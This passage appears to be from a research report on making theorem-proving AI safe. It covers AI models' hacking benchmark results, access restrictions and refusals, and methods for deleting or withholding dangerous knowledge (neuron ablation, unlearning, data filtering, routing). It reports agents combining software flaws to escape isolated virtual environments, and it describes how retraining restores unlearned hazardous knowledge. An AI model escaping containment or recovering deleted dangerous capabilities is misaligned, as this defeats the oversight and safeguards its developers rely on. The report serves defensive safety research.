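| ExploitBench, 41 flaws | Flaws exploited to run any code | 0 | 21 |
| ExploitGym, 898 flaws | Exploits of the intended flaw | 15 | 157 |
| AISI's network, 32 steps | Average steps completed | 16 | 22 |

Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole network attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It also succeeded 73 per cent of the time on AISI's expert-level hacking challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. But AISI points out that its network had no active defenders and that setting off an alarm carried no penalty, so the result doesn't show that the model could break into a well-defended company. On a second network, which simulated industrial equipment, Mythos Preview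 got stuck in the ordinary office computers before reaching the machinery.

A system can be very good at finding software flaws and very poor at exploiting them, and defenders of separation can point to Opus 4.6 as an example. Mozilla, which develops Firefox, confirmed all 112 flaws that the model found, but the model could exploit hardly any of them. In March, Anthropic described it as far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. On ExploitBench, every model tested could trigger the flaws, but few could do much with them.

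Opponents can reply that this gap lasted only one generation of models. Anthropic says it did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to write exploits. Carlini and colleagues attribute the skill to general improvements in "code, reasoning, and autonomy" and say the same improvements made the model better at patching.

One underlying improvement could explain both observations. Suppose, for illustration, that finding a flaw takes 2 steps, exploiting it takes 12, and a model completes each step with probability q. The chances of success are q² and q¹². At a q of 0.7, the model finds 49 per cent of the flaws but has only about a 1 per cent chance of completing an exploit. At 0.95, it finds 90 per cent of the flaws and has a 54 per cent chance of completing an exploit. A wide gap between finding and exploiting flaws in one model therefore doesn't show that the two skills are independent, and a small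 increase in general reliability may close it.

Anthropic's results and its statement about training are strong evidence that a general-purpose model can gain attack skills as a by-product of other training, but weak evidence that a prover trained only on mathematics would. A model can learn about exploits from ordinary text without anyone intending it, and Mythos Preview sometimes referred to published guides when working on known Linux flaws. Training it to repair programs could also have taught it a good deal about how they fail. Anthropic did not list formal proof among the improvements that led to its attack skills.

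*Feyospace-v1* (2026) reports that success in hacking contests also depends strongly on how developers train a model after pretraining, even among models from the same family. In November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of GPT-6 Astra with extra security training. It scored 48.5 per cent on ExploitGym, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026), and beat Astra even on most tasks that Astra had not refused.

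But Astra had already scored 42.4 per cent on ExploitGym, as Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reported in September, while the previous generation's security model, GPT-5.6 Cyber, scored 32.1 per cent. If the test conditions were similar, Astra's 10.3-point lead over the older security model, achieved as a general-purpose model, was larger than the gain it later got from security training. Developers who want to limit attack skills would therefore need to do more than leave security exercises out of training.

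### Do verification and attack scores rise together?

Mathematical skill and attack skill have risen together. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and 100 per cent on ExploitBench. OpenAI suspected that Astra might have seen some of the ExploitBench flaws in training, so it built a new test from 20 newer flaws. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The security company Irregular tested both models on current software and hardware. Its report, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and Sol solved 34, but neither solved any in the hardest group.

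The trouble is that Astra improved at almost everything, including browsing the web and office work. A model's attack score might therefore rise with its mathematics score even if neither skill had any effect on the other. Statisticians deal with this by asking whether two scores are still correlated among models of the same general ability. Let V, A and G be a model's scores for verification, attack and general ability, and let r(V, A) be the correlation between the first two. The correlation that remains after allowing for G is

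[r(V, A) − r(V, G) · r(A, G)] / √[(1 − r(V, G)²)(1 − r(A, G)²)].

As an invented example, suppose that skill at verifying software and skill at attacking it correlate at 0.8 across models, and that their correlations with general ability are 0.9 and 0.85. After controlling for general ability, the correlation between the two skills is only about 0.15, so nearly all of the link comes from general ability. If the two skills correlated at 0.9 instead, the remaining correlation would be about 0.59, which would suggest a much more direct connection. Twenty models would be too few to distinguish these cases reliably.

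The answer would also depend on the tests. V should measure proofs about software, which FrontierMath does not. G should leave out programming, because otherwise the calculation would remove part of the connection it is meant to detect. Researchers would also need versions of the models that don't refuse to attack. An experiment like the one proposed earlier for mathematics, comparing models before and after training on software verification alone, would be more informative.

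### Whole classes of inputs

A prover with no attack skills of its own could still help a person who has them. Ordinary testing tries one input at a time, whereas a prover can reason about a whole class of inputs at once. Suppose a program takes a 64-bit number x and fails only when

7x + 3 = 700,000,000,003.

Finding x by trying numbers in random order, at a billion a second, would take nearly 300 years on average. A line of algebra gives x = 100,000,000,000.

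Automatic solvers already do this for small pieces of code. A much stronger prover might do it for large programs, ruling out one family of inputs after another until only a few possibilities remained. An attacker wouldn't have to write a full specification, because some properties apply to almost any program, such as never writing outside its own memory. The prover wouldn't need any information about security either. As with the power grid discussed earlier, the attacker would supply the model of the target and ask the question.

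This is a good argument against treating a narrow prover as harmless, but it applies mainly to finding flaws. An attacker would still have to turn a flaw into an attack on a real system. The prover could save a great deal of work for someone who already knows how to do that, but an amateur could do more harm with a general-purpose model. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview one evening for an exploit and had a complete one the next morning.

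A prover gives defenders, but not attackers, a lasting guarantee. Once it proves a property of a program, no later system, however intelligent, can find an input that breaks that property as long as the program and the proof's assumptions don't change.

Searching for flaws gives no such assurance, as Firefox's recent history suggests. Mozilla fixed 22 security flaws after scanning the browser with Opus 4.6. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos finds 271 Firefox flaws* reports that Mythos Preview then found 271 in a later version. In November, Help Net Security reported that GPT-6 Cyber had found another 81 that Mozilla classed as high severity, after several generations of models had helped to harden the code. Some of these 81 may have been in new code, but earlier searches had probably missed others. If a program has 50 flaws and a search has a 95 per cent chance of finding each one, it has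 only about an 8 per cent chance of finding them all.

The defender's advantage has limits, though. A proof covers only the stated property and the code it is about. Mythos Preview found a memory flaw in a program written in a "memory-safe" language, which normally prevents such errors automatically. The flaw was in a section where the language lets programmers switch that protection off. A proof can similarly fail to protect a program if it ignores the unverified parts. When developers change the code, they may have to prove it safe again.

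Timing can favour attackers as well. If a failed proof exposes a flaw in software that people already use, its developers have to publish a repair. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, warn that the repair shows attackers where the flaw is before everyone has installed it. Verification is therefore safest before a program is released and riskiest for old, widely used systems, few of which have a specification. Carlini and colleagues expect language models to help defenders more in the long run but think attackers could have the advantage in the short term. The same is probably true of provers, since writing specifications takes time and attackers can start with whatever is unverified.

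### Restricting access to the skill

AI companies have so far responded mainly by controlling who can use a model's attack skills. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced on 1 September that Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get Astra's most advanced cyber features at first. OpenAI planned to extend them later through Daybreak Blue, an access programme for people who defend computer systems.

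Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the version of Astra for everyone else can review code for flaws and write patches, but refuses to produce even a demonstration exploit. OpenAI therefore set the limit between finding a flaw and using it, where the skills are easiest to tell apart.

These restrictions separate access to verification and attack skills, but not the skills themselves. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports that on a test called RemoteExploitBench, Astra refused every task even with Daybreak Blue access, while GPT-6 Cyber completed 95 per cent of them. Astra scored zero because it refused, so its score doesn't show how many of the tasks it could have done. Refusals can also fail. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra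 refused 91.5 per cent, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI backs up the refusals with automatic filters and closer monitoring of accounts it considers risky.

Restrictions meant to stop attackers also hinder defenders. In August, OpenAI gave vetted defenders a more permissive model because many had found that AI systems kept refusing their requests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). A company that restricted a prover in this way would have a harder problem, because a request to prove that no input gets past a login looks the same whether it comes from the login's owner or an attacker. The company would have to check who was asking and whose code it was. It could also try to remove cyber knowledge from the trained model or leave it out of the training data, but the logical link between proofs and counterexamples would remain.

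Controls on customers don't protect the developer from its own model either. OpenAI treats unauthorized action by the model as a separate danger that arises during training as well as after release. Help Net Security reports that in controlled tests, agents using GPT-6 Cyber and other OpenAI models combined flaws to escape isolated virtual environments and run code on the computers outside. A prover with similar skills might escape the same way, which is another reason to run it on the closed machine described earlier, with no network connection.

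## Whether mathematical skill sits in separable parts of a model

A company that wanted a safer theorem prover might try to delete knowledge of cyber attacks from a trained model. It could do this without harming the model's proofs if mathematics and hacking use different parameters. If they use the same parameters, any deletion that weakens the model's hacking will also weaken its proofs.

To locate mathematical skill in a model, researchers first run the model on mathematics problems and score each part by how much it contributes. A part may be a single parameter or a neuron, which is a unit that responds more strongly to some inputs than to others. The researchers then amplify the highest-scoring parts or remove them, usually by setting them to zero. Finally, they test the altered model on mathematics and other tasks.

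"Mathematics" in such studies can mean calculation (such as 226 − 68), informal reasoning (such as solving a word problem) or formal proof. A model might store these skills quite differently. Calculation matters least to a Lean prover, because Lean has tactics that do arithmetic automatically.

### Deleting mathematics from small models

For informal reasoning, Christ, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Math Neurosurgery*, introduced a method called MathNeuro. It gives each parameter the score

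S = |W| · ‖X‖,

where W is the parameter's value and ‖X‖ is the overall strength of the signal it acts on. A small parameter can therefore score highly if strong signals pass through it. The researchers usually added up the scores over 500 examples.

A high score on word problems isn't enough, because parameters that handle ordinary English will also score highly. MathNeuro therefore makes a second list from questions about reading comprehension or general knowledge, and selects

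(top K per cent on mathematics) minus (top K per cent on the other task).

Christ and colleagues tried this on five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Setting the selected parameters to zero left the models unable to solve school word problems, but harmed their reading and general knowledge only about as much as zeroing the same number of random parameters. Multiplying the selected parameters by 1.1, or by 1.01 in the largest model, raised scores on the word problems by 4 to 17 per cent.

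In the smallest Llama model, the selected parameters made up only 1.5 to 1.8 per cent of the total, spread fairly evenly through the layers. Christ and colleagues overstate the role of these parameters when they hold them responsible for nearly all of the model's mathematical performance, because a model can need certain parameters to do mathematics and still rely heavily on others.

The subtraction also hides how much mathematics shares with other skills. In that model, the researchers started with the top 15 per cent of parameters in each layer for mathematics. More than four-fifths of these were also among the top parameters for the other task, so the subtraction took them off the list. When the researchers removed the whole mathematics list from the models, without the subtraction, the models lost their other skills as well. Some of this overlap may come from the scoring rule, which measures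 the strength of a signal rather than its effect on the answer. But the results are consistent with mathematics having a small part of its own and also depending on a much larger shared part.

### Calculation, facts and logic

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied pure calculation in four models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. When Llama3-8B is given 226 − 68, one neuron becomes active because the answer lies between 150 and 180, and it makes every number in that range slightly more likely. Other neurons respond to different patterns, such as an even first number. No single neuron determines the answer, but their combined effects usually make the correct one, here 158, the most likely output. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics".

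About 200 neurons (1.5 per cent) in each of the middle and later layers were enough to reproduce most of the model's arithmetic. The researchers kept those neurons and replaced the activity of the others in those layers with its average over many sums. This is a stronger test than MathNeuro's because it shows that a small part is nearly sufficient as well as necessary. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) reports, in its summary of earlier work, that removing such neurons also leaves many other abilities comparatively unaffected.

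But Nikankin and colleagues tested only arithmetic problems with two numbers, and for Llama3-8B the numbers were no larger than 1,000. Even on these problems, about 45 per cent of the important neurons for each operation were unique to that operation, so addition and division are partly separate skills. The rules they found, about number ranges and even numbers, reveal little about how a model chooses a lemma for a proof.

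Calculation can also be separated from logic. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Goodfire used curvature to choose which parts of a 7-billion-parameter model to remove. Curvature measures how sharply a model's errors increase when its parameters change slightly in a particular direction. Average curvature is higher for directions the model uses on many inputs than for those it uses on only a few, because changing the latter has little effect on most inputs. The researchers split some of the parameters in three layers into pieces and ranked the pieces by curvature. They kept the highest-ranked pieces, which made up 60 per cent of the total curvature, and removed the rest.

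| Task | Share of original score kept (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Logic | 95–106 |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99 |
| Facts from memory | 74–86 |
| Mathematics, mostly arithmetic | 66–74 |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16 |

On a word problem about sheep, the edited model wrote the same reasoning as before but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. On a harder exam, its mathematics score fell from 23.4 to 15.8 per cent, while its computer science score stayed at about 26 per cent. The evidence that editing can improve logic is less convincing. In Merullo and colleagues' example, the edited model gets the right answer only after wrongly deciding that "False or not True" is true.

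Merullo and colleagues' edit seems only partly suited to a narrow prover. It spares logic while weakening arithmetic and factual memory, but a prover also needs rare facts, including the names and exact statements of thousands of lemmas in Lean's library. Accuracy fell most on the rarest facts. It dropped by 78 per cent on who runs which company, but barely changed on some of the most common kinds of fact. A search program might supply the missing facts, since the edited model did well when given the source text. However, Merullo and colleagues did not test Lean proofs. They also do not claim to have removed the facts permanently, and they expect that memorized text could resurface after further training.

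### Six larger models

The best recent evidence that reasoning skills are separate comes from Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*. They tested six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks in four domains. The formal reasoning tasks covered arithmetic, logic and predicting what a short program would print.

Each task used pairs of questions that differ slightly, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. A neuron's score was

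(activity on the first question − activity on the second) × sensitivity of the answer to that neuron.

A neuron therefore scores highly only if it responds to the difference and affects the answer. Tasks in the same domain shared an average of 12.9 per cent of their top neurons, defined as the highest-scoring 0.1 per cent for each task. Tasks in different domains shared 3.0 per cent. The researchers then disrupted the top neurons for one task and measured accuracy on all the others. The table gives the average fall in accuracy, in percentage points.

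| Domain of the disrupted neurons | Other tasks in that domain | Tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

This result resembles the human brain scans in which formal and social reasoning engaged different areas, and it supports the view that mathematical skill is largely separable. It is good evidence that a model's most specialized neurons differ between domains, but much weaker evidence that anyone could remove a model's skill in a whole domain.

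One reason is that, in their main experiment, the researchers replaced the neurons' activity rather than removing the neurons. They gave each neuron the activity it would have had on the other question of the pair, which pushes the model towards a wrong answer. When they set the neurons to zero in a model with 32 billion parameters, formal reasoning fell by only 6.2 points and social reasoning by 1.5. Most of the skill must have been elsewhere, or the model must have had other ways to reach the answer.

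Disrupting more neurons does more damage but is less selective. Disrupting the top 5 per cent in the same model lowered accuracy by 43.0 points within a domain and 16.6 points outside it. A developer who wanted to delete a skill completely might have to accept similar losses in the skills worth keeping.

The social result is also the least certain of the four, because the difference between 7.9 and 2.0 was not statistically significant. The tasks were also simple. In one, the model has to work out that Ali feels joyful after winning a competition, which is much simpler than persuading someone to hand over a password.

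Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Decodable But Not Detachable*, found much less separation between academic subjects. In three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, they measured how each neuron's activity was divided among four groups of subjects, one of them quantitative. None of the 939,008 neurons had more than 60 per cent of its activity in one group. Yet a simple classifier could identify the subject from the model's internal activity more than 85 per cent of the time. So a model's internal activity can indicate the subject even when no neurons are dedicated to it.

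When the researchers compared English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code, between 0.65 and 1.14 per cent of neurons did pass the 60 per cent mark. They attribute this to the training data. Chinese and code differ from English token by token, while questions about biology and physics share most of their vocabulary. If they are right, Lean might have some neurons of its own because of its unusual notation, even if the reasoning behind a proof uses the same neurons as any other reasoning.

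The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because Han and colleagues scored neurons by their effect on the answer, while Armstrong and colleagues scored them only by their activity. No model wrote a formal proof in either study, or in the studies of MathNeuro, arithmetic and curvature. *LLM Parameters for Math Across Languages* (2026) describes a core of mathematical parameters shared across languages and others that depend on the language of the problem. Lean might likewise use both the shared core and parameters of its own, in which case a search based on English word problems would miss some of the parameters behind a prover's skill.

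### The direction that safety needs

Most of these experiments remove mathematical skill and check whether language ability survives. A developer of a safe prover needs to do the reverse and remove skill at persuasion or cyber attack while keeping mathematical skill, which may not work even if the first does.

Suppose that mathematics uses reasoning and calculation, while planning uses only reasoning. Removing calculation would destroy mathematical skill and leave planning intact. But removing any part that planning needs would also harm mathematics, because mathematics uses everything that planning does. Now suppose that cyber attack uses reasoning and facts about computer networks. Deleting those facts would prevent the attacks without harming mathematics. In both cases, an experiment that removes calculation would destroy mathematical skill and leave the dangerous skill intact, so a developer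 can't learn from it which dangerous skills are removable.

A few of the results bear on the more relevant question of whether a non-mathematical skill can be removed while others are kept. When Han and colleagues disrupted social reasoning neurons, scores fell by 7.9 points on social reasoning and by only 2.0 on tasks in other domains. This is somewhat encouraging, but the damage to social reasoning was itself small.

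The results for code suggest less separation from mathematics. Armstrong and colleagues switched off the 2 per cent of neurons most selective for code and gave three models school word problems. The models scored 16, 17 and 24 percentage points lower than when random neurons were switched off. The measurements are noisy, and switching off random neurons raised the smallest model's score from 30.7 to 36.0. But the effect of the code neurons was large in all three models, and Han and colleagues also found that mathematics and code share many neurons. Cyber skill isn't the same as coding skill but usually depends on it, so it is likely to be harder to separate from mathematics than social skill is.

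Armstrong and colleagues did not try to protect mathematics when they chose which neurons to switch off. A developer could run MathNeuro in reverse, switching off the parameters most important for cyberattacks except those also most important for Lean proofs. This should do less harm to the proofs, but it would leave in place any reasoning that the two skills share, so the model might still be able to carry out attacks.

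Researchers should test such shared skills both after removing mathematics and after removing persuasion. A persuasion score might fall only because the model can no longer reason or write fluent English. Tests of deduction, reading and following a long plan would help to distinguish this from a loss specific to persuasion. If deduction collapses after either removal, the researchers have found reasoning that both mathematics and persuasion depend on. *Do LLMs and VLMs Share Neurons for Inference?* (2026) reports some sign of such a common part: many of the neurons that text models and image-reading models share for inference favour mathematical tokens.

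Even accurately locating a skill in a model may not give a developer much control over it. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) examines how models choose between plus and minus signs in two kinds of university mathematics. For one kind, removing a particular signal from five selected layers of a Llama model had more than seven times the effect of removing it from the most damaging of 40 random sets of five layers. According to the paper's title, however, finding where a skill sits does not imply that a model can be steered there.

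### Deleted knowledge that comes back

Developers can use unlearning, a form of further training, to try to remove dangerous knowledge from a finished model, for example about pathogens or cyber attacks, while keeping the rest. It can look very successful on tests given immediately afterwards.

Brief retraining often reverses unlearning. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) reports that, for one well-known method, fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples restored most of the hazardous capability. The capability must have been hidden, not lost, much like Goedel-Prover-V2's tool use. *KUDA* (2026), which proposes its own unlearning method, adds that storing a model's parameters at lower precision can also bring back the deleted information. Both papers conclude that existing methods mostly hide knowledge rather than remove it.

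*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) uses the split-list test suggested earlier for a prover's factual knowledge. It also cites work by Deeb and Roger in which retraining largely undid leading unlearning methods, with recovery rates above 88 per cent.

Unlearning would cause particular trouble for a prover. Fine-tuning on harmless, unrelated tasks can accidentally undo it, so a developer who deleted a model's cyber knowledge and then trained it on Lean proofs might restore that knowledge. RL may carry less of this risk than SFT because it changes a model less, but the developer should still test for the knowledge after the last round of training. Unlearning can also make a model respond badly to harmless questions that contain words from the deleted material. A prover that checks login software would constantly encounter such words, so it might fail at the proofs needed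 for computer security.

Some newer methods try to make the deletion last. The survey describes research suggesting that a standard method leaves the model in a state where small changes to its parameters are enough to reverse the unlearning. Sharpness-aware training aims for a state that small changes disturb less. Another method, MCU, alters both the dominant and the minor components of a model's internal activity, based on the observation that retraining easily reverses changes to the dominant ones but largely preserves changes to the minor ones. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* reports that, on a test of hazardous cyber knowledge, models treated with MCU scored markedly lower after retraining than models treated with other methods. This is promising, but the claim comes from the method's inventors, and resistance to one kind of retraining doesn't guarantee resistance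 to another.

*Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) reports more pessimistic results for its own method, K-FADE. None of the methods it tested, including K-FADE, reliably withstood 200 steps of fine-tuning at eight examples per step, a total of only 1,600 examples. K-FADE held up best when the new training text was ordinary encyclopedia articles but remained vulnerable to documents related to the deleted subject.

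A developer who keeps control of the model can repeat the deletion after each round of fine-tuning. In the same work, this took little compute and lowered scores on hazardous biology even in models that had just trained on the forbidden material. A company that runs a prover on its own machines could use this as one safeguard among several. It would not help once outsiders had downloaded or stolen the parameters, because they could retrain the model without repeating the deletion. Those outsiders would find it much harder to recover knowledge that developers had kept out during pretraining, because the model would never have learned it.

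## Building reasoners without knowledge of the world

Since deleted knowledge often comes back, some researchers try to control what a model learns in the first place. They filter dangerous subjects out of the training data, or direct knowledge of those subjects into parameters they can remove later. A more radical option is to train only on formal and synthetic material, so that the training data contains nothing about the world.

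### Filtering the training data

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models from scratch after removing text related to biological weapons. Their filter removed documents containing at least two terms from a list, about 8 per cent of the main training set. For the last stage of training, a gentler version passed the flagged documents to a small classifier and kept those labelled harmless. When the filtered models had to rate each possible answer on its own, they did no better than chance on the removed subject. Their scores on general knowledge, reading and common sense hardly changed.

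Removing whole documents also throws away harmless text. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead, trying to remove medicine while keeping biology. Their classifier used the words on both sides of each token, because "virus" can refer to a disease or a computer program. They replaced the medical tokens with a blank marker. An unfiltered model needed only about 1/7,000 of the computing power to predict medical text as well as their largest token-filtered model. With document filtering, it needed about 1/30.

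Filtering also became more effective as the models grew. Larger models should have recovered more of the missing medical knowledge if they could work it out from biology and chemistry. This supports the argument that a prover can't deduce facts nobody has given it. However, the largest model had only 1.8 billion parameters, and a superhuman reasoner might infer much more.

A model can learn a surprising amount from a little unwanted text in its training data. Rathi and Radford mention that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up basic French from short phrases in English documents. A prover might similarly learn about computers from stray comments in mathematical code.

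Filtering also works better on facts than on tendencies. O'Brien and colleagues found that removing toxic text had not consistently made another group's models harder to misuse. They suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which appears in few documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness, which don't depend on such knowledge. A filter might therefore keep a prover from learning how networks operate, but it wouldn't keep the prover from exploiting flaws in the proof checker, because it could learn to do that from its own rewards.

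### Putting knowledge in removable parts

Routing lets a model learn a dangerous subject but confines the knowledge to chosen parameters. *Gradient Routing* (2024) describes an early test on a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. Researchers steered what the model learned from stories that mentioned trees, forests or woodland into one region of the model, then deleted that region. The model also became worse at the other stories.

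In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) refined the method and used it to remove knowledge of biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. They reserved a small group of parameters in each layer for biology. Training on biology articles changed only these parameters. For some of the other articles, they switched the reserved parameters off so that the rest of the model learned to work without them. After training, they set the reserved parameters to zero.

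Routing works better than filtering when some text is mislabelled. Once a model uses certain parameters for a subject, it tends to use them for unlabelled text on that subject too. In another experiment, Shilov and colleagues tried to remove Spanish from a bilingual model but left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled. The remaining parameters learned only as much Spanish from them as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, about 0.7 per cent of the unlabelled total.

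Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, gave a model separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. A developer can switch each module on or off, so one training run produces 16 versions of the model.

These methods require training from scratch. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, start from a finished model made up of "experts", groups of parameters from which a router selects a few for each token. For each expert they calculate

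Δ = (how often the router picks it on dangerous text) − (how often it does so on ordinary text).

The researchers copy the eight experts with the highest Δ in each layer. During further training, dangerous text changes only the copies, and ordinary text changes only the original experts. They then remove the copies and apply a little conventional unlearning to what remains.

| Work | Largest model (parameters) | Removed | What survived | Effect of retraining |
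|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | Biology related to weapons | General skills, with no measured loss | Resisted about 300 million tokens on the removed subject |
| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion | Medicine | Other subjects, with a slight loss in biology | Recovery took 13 times as many tokens as for an unlearned model |
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | Biology | General knowledge, for 5 to 6 per cent more computing power | Recovery took 92 million tokens, compared with 13 million for an unlearned model |
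| Roland and colleagues | 5 billion | Four technical subjects | Other subjects, nearly unchanged | About as resistant as a filtered model to half a million tokens |
| Jin and colleagues, on Qwen3.5 | 35 billion | Biology related to weapons | School mathematics fell from 85.8 to 83.3 per cent | Biology rose from 32.4 to 42.8 per cent after 250 million tokens of general instruction data |

Before any removal, Qwen3.5 scored 83.2 per cent on the biology test, so about 80 per cent of the reduction remained after retraining, compared with only about 13 per cent for the best conventional unlearning method. But Jin and colleagues retrained the complete model, with the copied experts still attached, and removed them afterwards. Their result is good evidence that a developer can continue training a model without restoring the removed knowledge, but much weaker evidence that the knowledge would stay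 removed if an outsider downloaded the public version and trained it on dangerous text.

Removing cyber knowledge can also damage a model's mathematics. When Jin and colleagues removed it from Google's Gemma 4, the model's score on school word problems fell from 71.4 to 53.6 per cent. Ordinary fine-tuning brought the score back to 69.9, so most of the damage was repairable, at least for easy mathematics. Roland and colleagues warn that clean separation may be impossible when a dangerous skill overlaps heavily with a useful one. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) varies how mixed up biology is with a model's other knowledge and finds that unlearning does more collateral damage when they are more mixed.

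These experiments also removed less knowledge than might be necessary to make a prover safe. Roland and colleagues took out academic papers on cybersecurity but left most ordinary computer code in the main part of the model. They measured how well the model predicted security papers, not whether it could attack a computer. Jin and colleagues used multiple-choice questions. None of the five groups reported scores on Lean proofs.

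Biology made up 3.7 per cent of the tokens in Shilov and colleagues' training data. But a developer who wanted a prover to know nothing about people, institutions, computers or AI would have to filter out most of what people have written, which would amount to formal-only training.

### The cognitive core

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher formerly at OpenAI and Tesla, also wants to separate reasoning from knowledge, but because he thinks the knowledge partly gets in the way. In his view, training on internet text gives a model both facts and methods for solving problems. In an October 2025 interview quoted in Global Advisors' *Quote*, he proposed removing some of a model's knowledge and keeping only the "cognitive core" that solves problems. According to notes on the interview in Raydata's *Andrej Karpathy — “We’re summoning ghosts, not building animals” (Dwarkesh Patel)* (2025), the core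 would detect when it lacks a fact and look it up. Pixelbrix's *Karpathy in 2026* reports his estimate that the core would have roughly one billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

A cognitive core would not automatically be safe. Karpathy wants it to be useful for many tasks, so it would need access to the facts that a cautious developer would withhold. But building one would be strong evidence that a system can reason well while storing few facts.

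Critics doubt that reasoning can be separated from knowledge so easily. Sean Goedecke suggests that a model's grasp of a technique may depend partly on the examples it knows, so removing them would destroy the technique. He adds that small models may lack the broad abstractions that good reasoning needs. The commentator thezvi, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, argues that someone equally clever who knew far less would in practice be "kind of dumb". These objections are reasonable for a small core that has to solve every kind of problem, but weaker for a prover, which could be large and keep all its mathematical examples, since those are rarely dangerous.

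### Training on formal material

Some researchers first train a model on abstract data that contains almost no facts about the world. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) describes models of up to 1.3 billion parameters that started on the output of formal languages and simple algorithms. This material made up only 0.1 to 0.3 per cent of their data, but they did significantly better than models that started on ordinary language, code or informal mathematics. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) reports that such data builds useful structure in several parts of a model, though it is unclear which kinds of data would help a general-purpose model. *Logic Before Language* (2026) applies the idea to formal derivations, which are closer to proofs.

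The results give some support to the idea that some of the mechanisms of reasoning can develop before a model has any facts to reason about. But the models in *Procedural Pretraining* got at least 99.7 per cent of their data from the usual sources, so the experiment shows that abstract data is a useful way to start training but doesn't show that it is enough by itself.

It also provides little evidence about theorem proving. Even AlphaProof's network was trained on a great deal of code and mathematical text before it was trained on formal problems. Training the same network without that text would directly test formal-only training. The network could still use the same formal statements, although those began as problems in ordinary language. If it did nearly as well as AlphaProof, that would suggest a prover needs very little human language.

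### What a formal-only prover would read

Even a library of formal mathematics contains facts about people and machines. Files in Mathlib typically begin with a copyright notice and their authors' names, and comments explain the mathematics in English. Lean's standard library also includes functions that read files and start other programs. A developer who wanted to keep all of this from the prover would delete the notices, comments and irrelevant functions, then replace the remaining names with neutral symbols.

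Here is a statement about a login system before and after renaming:

```
theorem login_safe (u : User) (h : LoggedIn u) : GavePassword u
theorem t1 (x : A) (h : P x) : Q x
```

The prover would also receive the definitions of `A`, `P` and `Q`, with the names in them replaced too. These definitions would show how the login code works without revealing that it is for logins. The developer would keep a table of the original names on another machine, restore them in the finished proof and run the checker again. Consistent renaming doesn't affect whether a proof is valid.

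Removing the English from Mathlib does take away some help. Its names follow conventions, such as the ending `comm` in `add_comm` and `mul_comm`, which both let a prover swap the order of two numbers. A formal-only prover wouldn't know the English word "commutative", but it could learn what lemmas with that ending do. Random names would destroy this pattern, but replacing each part of a name separately, giving perhaps `a7_k2` and `a9_k2`, would preserve it without any English. Losing the comments might matter more, because they sometimes explain why a proof works.

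None of the provers described earlier trained on a renamed library, so any estimate of how much renaming would hurt performance is a guess. For example, good names might raise a prover's chance of picking the right lemma from 60 to 80 per cent. If a proof needs three lemmas, the chance of picking them all correctly would then be 51 per cent with good names and 22 per cent without, so the prover would need about 4.6 attempts on average instead of 2. If the proof needs ten lemmas, it would need about 165 attempts instead of 9. In practice the loss should be smaller, because the prover can check its progress in Lean after each step and doesn't have to guess all ten lemmas at once.

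Researchers could measure how much renaming the library reduces a model's ability to prove theorems by training two copies of a small model from scratch, one on the original library and the other on the renamed version, and testing both on the same theorems. Testing an existing prover on the renamed library would be a poor substitute, because its score might fall only because the new names were unfamiliar. Changes of format have distorted other tests in a similar way.

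### Relearning from the prompt

The strongest objection to all three designs is that a good reasoner might learn the missing facts from documents in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions about biology related to weapons, each based on the abstract of a scientific paper. Their filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. The models could resist this if they were also given "circuit breaking", further training that scrambles a model's internal activity on dangerous subjects. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and put the abstract in the prompt.

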